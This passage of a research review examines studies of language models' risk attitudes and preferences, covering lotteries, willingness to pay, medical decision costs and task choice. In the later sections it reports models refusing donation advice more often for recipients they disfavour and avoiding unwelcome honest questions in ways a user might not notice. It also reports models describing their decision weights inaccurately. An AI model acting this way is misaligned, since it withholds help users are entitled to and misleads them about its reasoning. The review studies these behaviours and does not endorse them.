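Asking for one sentence of explanation usually moved models towards the payoff maximizer. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, which would be surprising if explanations helped by improving the arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the payoff maximizer with either kind of explanation. Four of the reasoning models hardly changed, though Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the same pattern as the conversational models, and two of the open reasoning models changed when the prompt asked for mathematics.

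Ge and colleagues suggest that asking conversational models for mathematics makes them wordier but no better at it. The order of the reply may also matter. The prompts asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a conversational model may well have printed its letter first. In that case, only the request for an explanation could have affected the choice, because the explanation itself came too late. Reasoning models work through a problem before they begin their reply, which would help to explain why the request made so little difference to most of them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare explaining first with choosing first. Without that comparison, the results show that the wording of a request can change a choice, but they provide little evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

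Three pairs of lotteries are also too few to identify an attitude to risk. Suppose an agent's utility is the payoff raised to some power, with the same power for losses. With any power from 0.74 to 1.23, the agent would give the same answers as a payoff maximizer to all six questions with stated probabilities. An agent with a power of 0.75 values a 50% chance of $100 at about $40, and one with a power of 1.2 values it at about $56, but both would look risk-neutral in this study.

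The fitted numbers have the same problem. Ge and colleagues estimated a power of 0.87 for GPT-5.1, which lies outside their own 95% confidence interval of 1.28 to 1.35. The estimate suggests mild caution, while the interval suggests a taste for risk. They warn readers not to treat the fitted values as precise, and their main finding doesn't depend on those values. The difference between the two groups of models is large and remains after a check for random variation in the answers, but repeating the same three pairs can't show what would happen with a fourth pair.

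### Paying a user to wait

Reasoning can both correct a model's mistake and shift its answer on a matter of taste within the same experiment. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models, all now old, to act as a user's assistant and accept or refuse money for some inconvenience. They varied the sum and treated the amount a model accepted half the time as its price. They then repeated the test with waiting as the inconvenience, this time asking each model to reason before its final answer.

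| Model | Price of a 60-minute wait, direct answer | Price after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | under €0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €1.51 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €3.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €0.55 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €10.50 |

All six prices fell, although the changes for Llama and Claude are within the margin of error. Reasoning also made most of the models' strange refusals rarer or eliminated them. Without it, models sometimes refused €1,000 for waiting no time at all, or turned down round sums such as €10 and €100 while accepting amounts close to them.

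The refusals look like mistakes. Almost nobody who thought about it would want an assistant to reject €10 after accepting slightly less for the same wait. Refusing free money is a little easier to defend, since the reason one model gave when asked was that the offer was suspicious, and people sometimes react the same way. But the prompt gave no sign of a trick, and the models' answers changed when they reasoned.

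An hour of someone's time has no correct price, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mixtral's €7.95 or its lower price of €0.55 is closer to a preference, if Mixtral has one. Every model's acceptance pattern also became noisier after reasoning, whereas one would expect it to become less noisy if reasoning had uncovered a settled value. Other small changes had effects just as large. Putting the request in the user's own voice raised Gemini's price from €0.20 to €1.19 and lowered Claude's from €11.09 to €6.74.

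### A stable preference or reliable arithmetic

Reasoning models give steadier answers, and reasoning made most of the models in Ajayi and colleagues' study of values more coherent. Reasoning models may have firmer preferences, or they may calculate the average payoffs correctly every time and pick the option with the higher one. A calculation gives the same result whatever the order or wording, so the answers would look just like a firm preference for risk neutrality.

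Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, favour the second explanation for many recent models. They had models choose between a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and found the amount at which each model switched to the sure option. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 tokens has a switching point of about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. As the models approached risk neutrality, their answers also varied less with the format.

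The older models were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their reasoning and when all the sure amounts appeared in one prompt. Both conditions make it easier to calculate a gamble's average payoff and compare it with the sure amounts. This supports the idea that the older models were cautious partly because they failed to do the calculation, and that explanations helped by prompting them to do it.

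Models can also give stable answers without maximizing the average. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote some scenarios in which a bad outcome triggers a stated disaster, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models that were cautious in these scenarios stayed almost equally cautious when the researchers reworded the scenarios. Their answers shifted much more when the bad outcome was only a smaller number, such as lower revenue. The researchers suggest that a model is stable when the scenario leads it to settle on a single rule, whether maximizing the average or avoiding the disaster.

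A model that only compares averages should also behave the same at any stakes, since multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change which average is higher. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality from $10 to $10 million. The four newer commercial models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose answers had been almost perfectly risk-neutral with tokens, gave up about 8% of the average at the top of the range, so it would accept a sure $9.2 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Comparing averages can't by itself explain this added caution, although the models may be reproducing a human pattern from their training data.

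Some models also choose differently depending on who receives the payoff. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself but at 7.76 when choosing for a human. Claude Opus 5 was also more cautious when choosing for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and two others showed no meaningful difference, as one would expect of models that only do the arithmetic.

Claude Opus 5 is the clearest counterexample to the arithmetic explanation. In one scenario it managed a pension fund for teachers and could choose a sure 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. It calculated that the riskier fund had the higher average return but chose the sure 6%, reasoning that a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. It was strongly risk-averse in about half of the realistic scenarios, while most other models were nearly always neutral. Its preference was also the least stable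 among the four models in the detailed tests of wording and format, with a switching point that moved by up to 1.46 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues add that a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

Some evidence suggests that models have attitudes that carry over between tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) measures how readily a model chooses safer actions as it judges a situation to be more dangerous. For each model, this relationship was broadly similar across three tasks, but it differed between models. That pattern is hard to explain if all the models merely compute averages with varying accuracy.

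It also matters whether a model can reason before it answers. Buchanan and Foster found twelve models to be risk-averse when they had to answer with a single token, a condition the researchers compare to fast, intuitive judgment in people. Qwen3 8B was mildly risk-averse in those tests but close to neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests, where it ran with its default reasoning setting. The questions also differed, so reasoning may not be the cause. If it is, neither result is more the model's real preference than the other. Whether a company got cautious or near-neutral choices from the model would then depend on whether it let the model reason.

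### Separating a preference from a calculation

The simplest test is to do the arithmetic for the model by printing the averages, $50 and $60, beside the two options in the $50 item. A model that took the $50 because it couldn't work out the averages should then switch to the lottery, while one that dislikes risk should still take the $50. But printing the averages also hints that they matter, so the tester should print a different fact in another version, such as the 40% chance of ending up with nothing. If the first version moves a model towards the lottery and the second moves it back, the model is following whichever number the prompt draws attention to.

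In one set of questions, Dhoot and colleagues replaced exact probabilities with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". A model can't compute an average from these words, but a cautious agent can still avoid risk, so any consistent differences between models would have to come from something other than arithmetic.

Testers can also vary the reasoning. They could have a model start by listing the advantages of the sure $50 in one conversation and those of the lottery in another. A model with a firm preference should make the same choice both times. If it chooses whichever option it discussed first, the reasoning has produced the preference. Running this test with the risk-neutral and risk-averse sets of solved examples would show whether a model that resists one kind of influence also resists the other.

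## Whether stated and inferred preferences agree

Economists contrast stated preferences, which people report, with revealed preferences, which economists infer from what people do. These terms work well for shoppers who spend their own money, but it is unclear which one applies to a model's hypothetical choices. A model can describe itself as cautious with money, take the lottery in the $50 item, and then sign the safest contract on offer when it manages a budget. The description is a general statement about itself, while signing the contract is an act with effects beyond the answer. The lottery choice is hypothetical, since nobody pays the model anything.

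Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, treat a model's answer to a general question as its stated preference and its choice in an imaginary scenario as its revealed preference. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the model doesn't face a real choice in an imaginary scenario. They call a preference revealed only if the model has to carry out the task it picks. By their standard, Mazeika and colleagues' questions about kayaks and global poverty measured stated preferences, and so does the $50 item. A study can therefore report that stated and revealed preferences agree or conflict without ever observing the model act on a choice.

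### General principles and concrete cases

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and a few other subjects, such as "Do you think employees should be paid based on how much they contribute?" They put each question to a model in 11 wordings. They also wrote 124 scenarios in which each of two options stood for a principle, and compared how often the model endorsed a principle with how often it followed it:

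deviation = |share of scenarios that fit the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

A model that endorses pay by contribution in 9 of 11 wordings (0.818) and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios (0.5) has a deviation of 0.318. The researchers also calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It rises steeply when a model often makes a choice in the scenarios that it very rarely endorsed in its general answers.

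| Subject | GPT-4.1, deviation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, deviation | GPT-4.1, KL | Gemini 2.0 Flash, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.241 | 0.423 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| Risk | 0.466 | 0.260 | 0.698 | 0.117 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.248 | 0.367 | 0.091 |
| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 0.288 | 1.306 | 0.143 |
| Other | 0.321 | 0.632 | 0.458 | 1.233 |
| All | 0.371 | 0.355 | 0.697 | 0.424 |

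The abstract mentions four models, but only these two have results, and both are now old. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it stayed neutral in about 84% of its answers to the general questions, though it did pick options in the scenarios.

On risk, GPT-4.1's general answers predicted its choices much less well than Gemini's did. On one of the six risk questions its deviation was 1, meaning it endorsed a principle in every wording and followed it in no scenario. Small deviations are hard to interpret because the study has no baseline for chance. With this many questions, a model that tossed a coin for every answer would have an average deviation of about 0.2, close to both figures for fairness. At least one of the KL figures is also puzzling, because Gemini has a divergence of 0.000 on a risk question where its deviation is 0.312, and the divergence should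 be zero only when the two sets of shares match.

### When a changed answer is reasonable

In one set of questions, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a self-driving car to save five people when the car would hit one pedestrian, but not when it would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation, because a strict utilitarian would swerve both times. But the model had agreed only to sacrificing one life for five, which is consistent with refusing to sacrifice two.

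A pair of risk scenarios has a similar problem. The first offers a choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100. The second adds that most players recently chose the gamble. Both options average $50, so a risk-neutral agent may pick either one for any reason, including what other players did. Only an agent that had expressed a clear preference for or against risk would contradict itself by switching.

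Other changes are harder to defend. One pair of scenarios describes the same medical treatment as saving 100 of 300 patients or as letting 200 die, so a model that changes its choice is responding to the wording. In another pair, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner over the one with the higher income when playing Peter, but chose the higher earner when playing Kate. Its explanation for Kate's choice cited compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only difference between the two scenarios.

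Even the Kate example may not show a conflict between a model's preferences, because the general question was whether *people* put attractiveness before money. A model can give one answer about people in general and another about what a particular woman would choose without contradicting itself. The average deviation of 0.371 therefore combines contradictions, reasonable responses to new facts and answers to different questions.

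The answer options also affect how well models' stated preferences agree with their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then inferred a ranking of the same values, which they too call revealed preferences, from each model's choices in 3,000 imaginary dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both parts, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. Adding the options "Depends" and "Equal Preference" to the abstract questions alone raised the correlation for many models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Adding the options to the dilemmas as well brought the correlation close to or below zero for many models.

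Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. This explains the improvement, because only comparisons on which a model had a definite view remained, and the collapse, because some models were neutral in nearly every dilemma and left too few choices to rank. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on when the tester lets it abstain. The researchers also gave each model its own ranking of the values before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it.

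### Telling a belief from a preference

A model's choice can also conflict with its stated preference because the model has misjudged the facts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied this with medical decisions. A model reads a patient's details and then diagnoses an illness, rules it out or defers the decision. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, F the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing an illness and D the cost of deferring. The expected costs are:

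Diagnose the illness: (1 − p) × F

Rule it out: p × M

Defer: D

Leaving deferral aside, a diagnosis of illness is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, where p is the probability of illness, and M and F are the weights given to a missed illness and a false alarm. Suppose the true probability is 20% and a model diagnoses the illness. It may have estimated the probability at 60% and weighted both errors equally. Or it may have estimated the probability correctly and weighted a missed illness more than four times as heavily as a false alarm. Correcting the estimate would change the diagnosis only in the first case.

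Yamin and colleagues therefore asked the model for the probability in a separate conversation and treated its answer as its belief. They then looked for the costs that best explained its decisions, using the choice formula that Buchanan and Foster applied to portfolios. A change in the assumed randomness can offset multiplying all the costs by the same number, so only the ratios between the costs are meaningful. They also asked each model what costs it would use, in general and for particular patients. No patient received treatment, so the study compares statements with hypothetical choices.

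The study used four diagnostic problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. The table shows how often a model's decision was the best one given its reported belief and each set of costs.

| Model | Costs it reported in general | Costs it reported for the case | Costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
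| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

For three of the four models, the inferred costs describe the decisions much better than the model's own account does. All four reported a higher cost for a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. Some models deferred almost every time on some problems, and a rule of "always defer" would match those decisions well but reveal little about how the model weighs the two errors. The costs Llama reported for particular cases did almost as well as the inferred ones.

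The inferred preferences were also less stable than settled preferences should be. When the researchers put a model's own probability into the prompt, its decisions became more consistent, matching the newly inferred preferences 85% to 100% of the time. But the preferences themselves changed, and the models deferred less, as if deferring had become worse. Showing a model its own probability shouldn't change how bad it is to defer or to miss an illness.

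Yamin and colleagues used the inferred costs to predict how much better a model would do, by a given standard, after two kinds of help. When they told a model which costs to use, larger predicted gains tended to go with larger actual gains (correlation 0.56). When they gave it the correct probabilities instead, the correlation was −0.26, because the new information altered the apparent preferences along with the beliefs. Separating beliefs from preferences is therefore useful for analysing a set of decisions, but it doesn't show that a model stores them separately. Similarly, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that when agents moved around grid worlds described in text, changes in their beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the action they favoured.

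### A vote and a maximum price

Alexander and Kling's water-quality survey compares two ways of asking what a clean-up is worth. In both, as in the studies above, the model only answers questions and doesn't act on its answers. Alexander and Kling had the model advise a household of four, so that a failed test would count as bad advice rather than an unusual preference.

Each model advised on nine policies, which combined three levels of improvement with three regions: the household's own watershed, a watershed elsewhere and a much larger region that included the home. It voted ten times on each policy at every combination of ten tax levels and three household incomes ($35,000, $75,000 and $200,000). This produced 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 in all, two of which were unreadable. The models could reason before they voted. The researchers valued each policy at the first tax level where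 fewer than half the votes were "yes".

| Test | What theory predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Fewer "yes" votes as the tax rises | At $3,000 and an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 voted yes 0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 8%, but GPT-4o mini 87% and Claude Haiku 4.5 100% |
| Size of the improvement | A clean-up that includes another is worth at least as much | One violation, by Haiku, small enough to be chance |
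| Distance | A watershed elsewhere is worth less than the household's own | Held in all 33 scored comparisons |
| Size of the region | The large region is worth at least as much as the home watershed inside it | Sonnet 5 and Terra always passed; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed five of eight |
| Income | Value doesn't fall as income rises | No violation in 69 scored comparisons |

Sonnet 5 and Terra, the two newest models, had perfect records on the comparisons that the researchers could score. The researchers could not score some comparisons because both values were above the top tax of $3,000. The later tests can measure almost nothing about a model that votes "yes" at every price, as Haiku does at this income.

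Haiku voted "yes" in all 600 of its first-round votes, but it named much lower maximums in answer to open questions. GPT-4o mini showed a similar conflict, with median maximums of $400 to $1,200. The open questions described a household with a higher income than the one in these votes, which should have raised the maximums that the models named. The conflict resembles the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people, except that Haiku's votes showed no sign of a limit.

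The open answers were also an unreliable standard. For the same river and household, Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as large, and GPT-4o's 2.3 times as large, when the models were allowed to reason before naming a figure instead of replying with only an amount.

Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes" in their prompt. A bias towards "Yes", caused by the order or the wording, would raise the share of "yes" votes at every tax. For Sonnet 5 and Terra, this would mostly make the estimated values too high. For Haiku, it could explain the whole result, in which case the votes would contain no information about what the clean-up is worth. They plan to test the reverse order.

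A model could pass every test with a rule of thumb, such as setting values at a fixed share of income and lowering them with distance. Sonnet 5 and Terra did respond to income more strongly than people do. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the values implied by their votes rose by 1.0% to 2.2% for each 1% of extra income, while surveys of people usually find a rise well below 1%. Both models ran under names without version dates in rounds a week apart, so some comparisons may mix two versions of the same model.

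### Whether models act on their preferences

A few recent studies have gone beyond hypothetical questions to examine the work models do. The most varied is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which asked five unnamed leading models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with those from the paired choices. The researchers then tested three kinds of behavior in separate conversations.

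First, a simulated user asked the models for advice on which of two recipients to support, and the models' recommendations correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with their own preferences. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question in the same format. A request to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients is a better test, and the correlations there were still 0.80 to 0.91.

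The second was refusal. Models often declined to give advice on donations, and all five declined more often for recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Nobody had told the models to act on their preferences, and a refusal affects the user directly.

The third was the quality of their work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no clear relationship. The differences were under one percentage point. The models also worked as agents with web search and programming tools on 53 research tasks and 16 computer-security tasks. Each model was told that the task would benefit one of its five most or five least preferred recipients. No model did significantly better for the recipients it preferred.

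Slama and colleagues warn that this last test could have missed small effects. On the security tasks, each model had 400 attempts for preferred recipients and 400 for the others. If a model succeeded in about 80% of attempts, the test would have missed a real difference of five percentage points more often than not. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which is not how people normally use agents.

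*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives stronger evidence that preferences don't affect effort. In it, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities that predicted new choices well, then told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. The texts were essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures. Other models compared pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

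| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard or no such appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of texts, is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this, since an appeal for effort improved the texts in 25 of the 28 combinations. Nor does complete indifference to what the sponsor would fund, since harmful outcomes made the texts worse.

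This result doesn't prove that the utilities are meaningless. A good surgeon may like some patients more than others and still operate equally well on all of them. Companies train models to be helpful whoever benefits, which could produce the same pattern. But the experiment doesn't support using a model's choices between outcomes to predict how hard it will work.

Preferences about the work itself may have more effect. Wang and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they picked. One choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models chose the shorter version more often for dull tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the amount of text was the same. This difference was larger in more capable models. Dislike of tedium is one possible explanation, but a model might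 also choose the shorter version because it expects to make more mistakes in a longer task, such as a long list of conversions.

The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. With other features equal, they would choose such a question over an ordinary one in only about 14% of comparisons. An agent free to choose which questions to deal with first could put these questions off without the user noticing.

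Having to do the chosen task makes the choice "revealed" only if doing it matters to the model. An economist who pays out one of a person's chosen lotteries knows that the person wants money, but Wang and colleagues have no independent evidence that a model would rather avoid an hour of alphabetizing. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of task choice but reads the answer from the probabilities of the first token, before the model has begun any work. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) sets rewards in coins against the content that models liked, and acknowledges that in some trials the models may just have been comparing numbers of coins.

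Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) come closest to testing economic questionnaires in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave three open-weight models 15 economic choice tests, ten of them established instruments, and had the models play three games with a scripted partner. In one game, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the two players combined. In another, the players risk losing their savings if together they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

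Abels and colleagues described preferences in the tests and the games with the same formula. In simplified form, it is

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental benefit

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner. Their analysis of the games also accounted for shortsighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move and occasional random choices, so that these wouldn't be mistaken for selfishness. To vary the preferences, they gave each model 24 different characters to play and also ran it without one.

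Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but preferences and habits estimated from one game did help to predict play in the others. One explanation is that most test questions involve one motive at a time, while in the games the motives conflict. Another is that the games all use the same tokens, range of moves and kind of partner, so some agreement between them would appear anyway. In either case, a company that wanted to know how its agent would share a resource would learn more from watching it play a related game than from giving it a questionnaire.

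### The missing test of criterion validity

None of these studies used a keyed test of economic rationality. No published study appears to compare models' scores on such a test with their behavior as agents, so the criterion validity of these tests is unmeasured. The closest evidence is the experiment by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, in which training on economics questions also improved play in simple games, but those games resembled some of the questions. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examines how well other benchmarks predict scores on economic ones, but uses no criterion outside the benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues for judging agent tests by how well their rankings hold up on new tasks, but leaves much of that proposal untested.

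A study could fill this gap by turning the $50 item into a purchasing task. The agent would buy supplies for a firm and choose between a contract that is certain to save $50,000 and one with a 60% chance of saving $100,000. It would have to work out the odds from delivery records, place the order and work within the remaining budget in later rounds. The researchers would vary the odds from task to task to find where the agent switched contracts.

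The researchers would instruct half of the agents to maximize average savings and give the other half no such goal. The first group's savings would show whether agents that score high on the keyed test also make good decisions. For the second group, the researchers would compare the switching point on the job with the switching point in ordinary lottery questions, and with how cautious the model says it is. Both comparisons would need separate conversations, so that a model couldn't match its earlier answers.

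Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the keyed score would have to predict savings better than a mathematics score does, not just correlate with them. The study would also need many models. With 20 models, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 50 it must reach about 0.28. Models from the same company share much of their training, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of models.

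The job itself could also create the result. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that a simulated market partly produces the behaviour that researchers attribute to the agent. If the records describe a supplier's failures vividly, a neutral model may look cautious. Researchers should therefore repeat the choice in several settings, such as insurance, hiring and travel, and vary how the records present the risk. They should also tell some agents that the orders are real and others that they are an exercise. Alexander and Kling list this as an open question for language models. If a model is bold in an exercise but careful with real orders, even a well-designed simulation would be a poor guide.
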